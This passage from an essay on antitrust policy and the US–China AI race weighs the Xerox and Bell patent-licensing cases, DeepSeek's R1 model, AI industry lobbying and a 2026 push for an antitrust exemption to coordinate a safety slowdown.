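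Mamrak supports much of this account. Xerox had refused to license its patents to other makers of plain-paper copiers and had sued those who entered the market anyway. The Federal Trade Commission brought a case in 1972, and in the 1975 settlement Xerox agreed to license its copier patents at home and abroad for royalties of no more than 1.5% of a licensee's revenue. By 1977 Xerox's share of new copier placements, which changes faster than its share of all copiers in use, was below 20%, and prices had fallen by more than 30% since 1972.

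To find out who used the patents, Mamrak compared 2,210 narrow technology categories by how many of their patents Xerox had to license. Other companies filed about 160 extra patent applications a year in the affected categories, while Xerox filed 16 to 30 fewer. Established Japanese companies accounted for nearly all the increase. The effect on American companies was too small to distinguish from zero.

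This is the strongest evidence for Atkinson in any of these cases. An American settlement increased innovation by Japanese companies. American offices got cheaper and better copiers, which is what antitrust normally aims for, but anyone concerned with national leadership could reasonably count the result as a loss. The licences were only part of the cause, though, because American companies could get them on the same terms. Mamrak explained in ProMarket that Canon, Ricoh and other Japanese firms concentrated on small, cheap machines, whereas IBM went after customers who made large numbers of copies.

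Stoller's half of the Xerox story also gives some support to Atkinson and Lind. Xerox opened its Palo Alto laboratory in 1970, when it still had almost the whole plain-paper copier market. Monopoly profits paid for the laboratory's inventions, as they would expect. Xerox then made little commercial use of them, which fits Stoller's argument.

Japan's attempt to create champion carmakers supports Stoller's case better. In the early 1960s the Ministry of International Trade and Industry wanted to merge the country's carmakers into a few groups and keep newcomers out. Honda, then a motorcycle company, resisted and rushed its first cars to market in 1963, before the ministry could get the power to stop it. The bill that would have granted that power failed, and Honda went on to build the plants that Stoller contrasts with GM's. The ministry's plan would have shut out one of Japan's most successful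 carmakers. But Japan also protected its carmakers from imports and foreign investors while they grew, so the episode is evidence against choosing winners in advance, not against protecting a whole industry whose companies still compete at home.

### Government as the customer

Stoller says the price of silicon chips fell from $1,000 to $25 by 1963, "entirely because of demand created by the Apollo and Minuteman programs". Apollo was the Moon programme and Minuteman a nuclear missile. If "entirely" is right, antitrust did nothing to lower the price. He could reply that licensing helped create the companies that competed for those orders. Fairchild supplied chips for Apollo's guidance computer and Texas Instruments supplied them for Minuteman. That is plausible, but it would mean that antitrust and government orders worked together, and we can't tell from this history how much either would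 have achieved alone.

The Bell study avoids part of this problem. It compares patents within the same technology class, so a surge of military spending on electronics should have raised citations in both groups. But it isolates only the effect of free licences on later patents, which is a much narrower question than what caused national leadership. The United States also came out of the war with its factories intact while those of its main rivals were in ruins, and it had taken in many of Europe's best scientists. It might have led the world for a generation even with weaker antitrust enforcement.

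### How far the cases carry over to AI

Patents were the main obstacle for Xerox's competitors. Charles River Associates' *How compulsory licensing shaped innovation in the Xerox case* (2026), a notice about Mamrak's journal article, concludes that compulsory licensing can work when patents are the main obstacle and newcomers are well placed to use the technology. A company trying to catch up in AI mostly needs chips, electricity, engineers and money, which a patent licence doesn't provide.

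An order to share trained models or technical know-how would help more, but Chinese companies might benefit as Japanese ones did from Xerox. That risk depends partly on how officials write the order. After the 1956 decree, foreign companies could use Bell's patents for free but did not get its technical assistance. By ITIF's account, Xerox had to give its Japanese competitors the blueprints as well.

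Regulation also made Bell unusual. Its regulated telephone rates let it earn a return on its investment, so it had little reason to cut research when it lost control of its patents. The staff of Bell Labs grew from 6,000 in 1950 to 15,000 in 1965. Watzinger and colleagues say they would be surprised if other companies reacted so mildly. An AI developer has no guaranteed return, and might well spend less on its next model if it had to give the current one away.

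Bell's control over its customers is easier to compare with AI. A company that owns a cloud service, a phone operating system or popular office software can favour its own AI models over a competitor's, much as Bell's local companies favoured Western Electric. Free patents did not overcome this favouritism in telephone equipment, and innovation picked up after the 1984 breakup ended it. In AI, a court could forbid the favouritism, or separate the model business from the products that distribute the models, without dividing the computers used to train them.

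## How the argument changed after DeepSeek

On 20 January 2025 the small Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an AI model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. R1 came close to matching o1, OpenAI's reasoning model. DeepSeek said it had needed far less money and far fewer Nvidia chips than its American rivals, as Goldman reported in *DeepSeek just flipped the AI script in favor of open-source* (2025). DeepSeek also made R1 an open-weight model, publishing its trained parameters so that anyone could download and run it, but did not disclose its training data (GBH, 2025).

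The stock market took a week to react. On 27 January Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI models, lost $589 billion in market value, according to Bloomberg Opinion's *DeepSeek bursts Nvidia's bubble* (2025). No American company had ever lost so much in a day. If developers could train a good model on a few thousand chips, they might not need to buy hundreds of thousands. R1 also seemed to contradict the second premise of the national champion argument, that only the largest firms have the resources to advance AI.

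### What the $6 million covered

Many reports said DeepSeek had built its model for about $6 million. Drop Site News' *DeepSeek just proved Lina Khan right* gives a figure of $5.5 million for computing on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which DeepSeek used because US export controls kept it from buying more powerful ones. That figure is an estimate of what it would have cost to rent the chips to train V3, a general model that DeepSeek released in December 2024 and then trained further to make R1.

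The estimate leaves out research, earlier experiments, salaries, the extra training that produced R1, and the price of the chips. Buying 2,048 of those chips would have cost several times $6 million. Chinese media reported that DeepSeek's owner, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had about 10,000. So a start-up with only $6 million could not have done the same.

DeepSeek still used its chips very efficiently. According to Drop Site, it used 2,048 for training, while OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 chips of an older type. Drop Site also compares DeepSeek's figure with the 600,000 chips that Meta wanted to own, but that comparison is less fair because it sets one training run against a company's whole stock.

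In *DeepSeek*, Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that the same methods would have given better results with more computing power, and that American laboratories could now use them too. R1 therefore showed that a small company could cheaply get close to the leaders soon after they had shown what was possible, but not that it could take the lead on a small budget. DeepSeek's funding does help Stoller's side on one point, since a hedge fund, High-Flyer, financed the company, which did not need a technology giant's money.

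### Two readings of R1

A search found no immediate response to DeepSeek by Stoller. The best-known antimonopoly response came from Lina Khan, who had just left the Federal Trade Commission. In *Stop Worshiping the American Tech Giants*, Khan (2025) called DeepSeek a "canary in the coal mine", a warning that weak competition at home leaves American technology companies vulnerable to Chinese rivals. She admitted that nobody knew exactly how much more efficient DeepSeek's models were. But a cheap challenger had caught up with the American giants even though they had more cash, data and computing power, and Washington had banned sales of the best chips to their Chinese competitors.

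Khan blamed the giants, which she said had stayed dominant mainly by buying rivals and shutting out others. Her main example from AI was the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Google researchers published it in 2017, but Google made little use of it, and independent companies realised its potential. Khan wanted AI developers to release enough information about their models for smaller companies to build on them.

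Tom Wheeler, the former communications regulator, had made a similar case a few days earlier in Brookings' *DeepSeek is not a good reason for Big Tech to become more powerful* (2025). He wrote that Google's engineers had built a chatbot more than two years before ChatGPT appeared, but their managers held it back, perhaps because it threatened the search business. He added that China had chosen Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba as its AI champions and subsidised them, yet a hedge fund built DeepSeek. Drop Site went furthest, saying that protection from domestic competition had let the American companies atrophy.

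But R1's success is weak evidence that Google or Amazon had stopped innovating, because the model it nearly matched came from OpenAI, itself a newcomer and one of Wheeler's own examples of a disruptive start-up. DeepSeek's efficiency may also have come more from its shortage of good chips than from the amount of competition in either country.

Critics of the antimonopoly movement drew the opposite lesson. Mark Jamison of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, thought Khan had contradicted herself by saying both that foreign competitors might overtake the giants and that the giants faced too little competition. In *DeepSeek’s Direct Challenge to Antitrust Orthodoxy* (2025), he argued that barriers to entry are always temporary, because DeepSeek had overcome a shortage of chips, data and money that regulators considered insurmountable. The International Center for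 Law & Economics (ICLE), also sceptical of antitrust intervention, made much the same point in *DeepSeek Shows There’s No AI Monopoly*.

Jamison's argument is good when applied to AI models, but weaker when he extends it to search, online retail, social media and advertising, the markets in the government's lawsuits. A new AI model doesn't come with a social network's users or a shopping site's sellers. But he turned out to be partly right about search. In September 2025 the judge in the Google search case refused to make the company sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search engines.

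ICLE later also objected to how regulators define markets. Its paper *The Missing Rival* says competition authorities in America and Europe worry that a few Western companies will dominate AI, but hardly consider competition from China. The objection is reasonable where customers can switch to a Chinese model, but some can't. An American defence agency, for example, is unlikely to treat DeepSeek as a substitute for an American supplier. Downloading a Chinese model also doesn't help a developer whom a cloud company or phone maker has shut out.

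Robert Atkinson's think tank, ITIF, put more weight on what the giants had contributed. According to ITIF's *Why Is the FTC Working With Temu While China Advances in AI?*, Google invented the transformer, Amazon pioneered the cloud computing that start-ups rent, and big companies funded much of the work at OpenAI and Anthropic. ITIF compared DeepSeek to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957, and asked readers to imagine President Eisenhower responding to Sputnik by breaking up the big technology companies of his day. The comparison is awkward because Eisenhower's Justice Department had made AT&T license its patents for free the year before Sputnik. ITIF also conceded that DeepSeek "does not vindicate or discredit antitrust policies", a more careful conclusion than Jamison's or Drop Site's.

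### Stoller on data centres and rare earths

Stoller took up the technology race with China in October 2025, after Beijing announced worldwide controls on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for advanced electronics. By then American companies were spending enormous sums on data centres. In his newsletter's *Monopoly Round-Up*, Stoller called AI a real technological innovation but said the investment in it was a bubble that was holding up the American economy. He wrote that a few people at the companies that earn most of the profits had bet on data centres on behalf of the whole country. China could now decide whether Americans would get the materials to keep building them.

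He used Mark Zuckerberg as an example of how little restraint such people faced. Zuckerberg had spent $45 billion on the "metaverse", a set of virtual reality projects that mostly lost money. Investors did not object, and his fortune doubled to more than $200 billion.

China accounted for 70% of rare-earth mining, 90% of processing and 93% of magnet manufacturing, according to The American Prospect (2025). But Beijing paused the new controls within weeks, as The New York Times (2025) reported on 30 October, so the threat did not stop construction.

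Stoller's argument combines two risks that need different remedies. If Congress had split the giants into twenty companies, all twenty would still have needed Chinese rare earths, and only new mines and processing plants outside China would change that. Concentration matters more to his other claim, that a few executives made the bet. Twenty companies might have tried a wider range of ideas, but they might also have rushed into the same boom, as many telecommunications companies did in the 1990s.

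Wheeler (2026) later warned in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that if the boom ended in a crash like those in the railway industry, dominant firms could absorb their rivals unless regulators acted first. On this view, a bubble could make the industry more concentrated even if the dominant firms caused it.

### From avoiding breakups to asking for help

Until 2022 the companies mostly cited China to argue that the government should leave them alone, but after DeepSeek released R1 they increasingly cited it to ask for government help. They had done this before. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an enormous AI project and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

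In 2025 OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice to the Trump administration on AI policy. It cited competition with China as a reason to build data centres faster, use more AI in government and loosen copyright restrictions on training data. In its AI Action Plan that summer, the administration promised faster approval for infrastructure and more government purchases of AI. Much of this would help small developers as well as large ones, so it isn't strictly protection for a national champion. But the companies best placed to build data centres and win federal contracts were already large.

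The next target was state law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In a May 2025 issue of their newsletter on corporate power, J.D. Scholten and Justin Stofferahn had described the states as an increasingly important defence while the administration was weakening federal enforcement. The American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, ran advertisements about the race with China, and its chief executive said a patchwork of state laws would give China a chance to surge ahead.

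The companies kept asking Congress for a single national standard. They lobbied harder in June 2026, the day after President Trump signed an order on advanced AI, though Semafor thought a bill was unlikely to pass that year. Some were also becoming less hostile to state regulation. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that state safety laws had begun to resemble each other and that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported one in Illinois. If companies can accept similar state laws, the differences among those laws are a less convincing reason to think that regulation will put China ahead.

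Companies also used the race with China to justify opposite policies on chip exports. Anthropic wanted tighter controls to keep China from building powerful AI first. Nvidia, which sells the chips, called such controls misguided and said America would win by sharing its technology with the world. Someone could agree with both companies that America must beat China and still not know which policy to choose.

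Spending on AI lobbying has grown quickly and reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026). In the second quarter of 2026, OpenAI spent $1.2 million, its highest quarterly total, and Google spent $3.57 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). These sums cover lobbying on many subjects and don't show how much the China argument helped.

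### The antitrust exemption

In 2026, AI companies began asking for an exemption from antitrust law. The law restricts agreements between competitors, even when none of them is a monopoly, so companies can worry that cooperating will get them into legal trouble.

The first proposals were narrow and partly about China. In April OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information about Chinese developers that trained their models on the answers of American ones, a practice called distillation, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). In July members of both parties introduced a House bill, which AIP lists as the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026*, on how antitrust law applies when companies share information about the risks of advanced models. Senators had also secured a narrow exemption in that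 year's defence bill, as Gold reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026).

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a much broader request. He called for a deliberate slowdown in AI development for safety, and for rivals to be allowed to coordinate it. *Making Sense of AI Dread?* (Barrett, 2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk quickly endorsed the idea of a slowdown.

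This request reversed the old argument. In 2021 the industry's allies said antitrust would slow American companies down and help China, whereas Amodei said antitrust was stopping AI companies from slowing down together. President Trump rejected a slowdown because the United States had to beat China, so this time the China argument worked against AI companies that wanted relief from antitrust.

Officials were suspicious for another reason. Andrew Ferguson, the Republican chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said the AI companies were asking for both an antitrust exemption and regulations that would keep out new competitors. Godoy noted in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (2026) that Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. In *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, Law360 reported a similar response from the administration.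 Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse" and proposed their own structure for safety talks between the companies.

The industry was not united either. According to Hoffman's *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely* (2026), Zuckerberg wanted no part in anything like a cartel. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking contributors whether cooperation on safety needed special protection or existing law already allowed it.

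Ferguson's suspicion is understandable, because an agreement to release new models more slowly could protect the companies that already lead. But such an agreement could also reduce a real danger, and a company that slowed down alone might lose customers to the others. Barrett thought Amodei should slow his own company anyway. The dispute is about how to coordinate on safety without creating a cartel, and Stoller's case against national champions doesn't settle it.

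### Does China restrain its own giants?

The fourth premise is that China will not restrain its giants. ITIF repeated it after DeepSeek, saying that Beijing had never really cracked down on its technology companies. It argued that the government punished Alibaba because its founder, Jack Ma, had defied the Communist Party, and that China has a "pro-trust" policy of encouraging or requiring companies to merge so that they can win abroad.

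This goes too far. In 2021 Chinese regulators fined Alibaba about $2.8 billion for making merchants sell only through its platforms, and blocked Tencent's planned merger of two video game streaming companies. These are ordinary subjects for antitrust law, whatever the political motive. ITIF has a better case that the enforcement is unreliable. Zheng (2023) found in *The Chinese Antitrust Paradox* that the state's large role in the economy makes it especially hard for Chinese antitrust to put competition ahead of protecting particular competitors, and that this problem had persisted or worsened in several areas, including internet platforms.

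China is still debating how to apply antitrust law to AI. A former head of Chinese antitrust enforcement has called for the country to quickly issue guidelines against monopolies built on data, algorithms and closed models, according to MLex's *China urged to fast-track AI antitrust guidelines as competition risks mount*.

China's AI companies compete fiercely. War on the Rocks describes price wars that destroy profits, founders who poach each other's researchers, and provincial governments that fund rival champions. Transformer found no sign that Beijing was trying to pool the country's computing power for one large project. China therefore supports the industry with public money but does not rely on a single company. This resembles the competition among Japan's carmakers more than the plan that would have shut out Honda, and it suggests that a country can copy some of China's support for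 AI without protecting a monopoly.

DeepSeek is not typical of Chinese companies. Kevin Xu, a technology writer and investor, said in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek* that the company was more like a university laboratory and was organised differently from most technology companies in China or the United States. Wheeler was right that the official champions did not build R1, but Alibaba, one of China's technology giants, has since become a leading developer of open-weight models.

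### Who leads in late 2026

By December 2026 the strongest publicly available models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Khan had used Google as an example of a giant too slow to exploit its own invention, but a dominant company evidently can catch up. Her explanation may still be right for the years before ChatGPT, since Google moved much faster once a competitor threatened its search business.

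Size has not guaranteed a leading AI model, though. ITIF's *Antitrust and AI* cited 2025 spending plans of $100 billion at Amazon (most of it for AI), $75 billion at Google and at least $60 billion at Meta as proof of a thriving industry. But Amazon, Meta and Apple have not produced models that match the leaders'. A country that had chosen its AI champions in 2020 by their research budgets would have backed several companies that fell behind and missed two that now lead.

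The two newcomers do depend on the giants. Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. ITIF counts such deals as a benefit of having large companies. Alvaro Bedoya, then a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, warned that the same deals could give cloud companies a reason to limit access for start-ups they had not invested in. Both could be true, since a large company can fund one start-up while limiting access for others.

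The White House sees no problem with concentration. Ryan Baasch, an economic adviser there, counted at least five leading American laboratories in March 2026 and told enforcers to be wary of intervening, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, also reject the view that high training costs and user-generated data will leave the market to a single company. If they are right, breaking up AI developers is less urgent, but so is protecting them, because the country does not depend on any one of them.

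Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, which are some months behind the American leaders. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says the gap between the two countries' best models, once 12 to 14 months, had narrowed to two or three. China has not overtaken the United States, which Khan feared might happen, but America's much larger spending has produced only a short lead. Some of the catching up may come from distillation. If so, Chinese developers benefit from what American companies spend on their models, and making those companies larger would not stop the copying.
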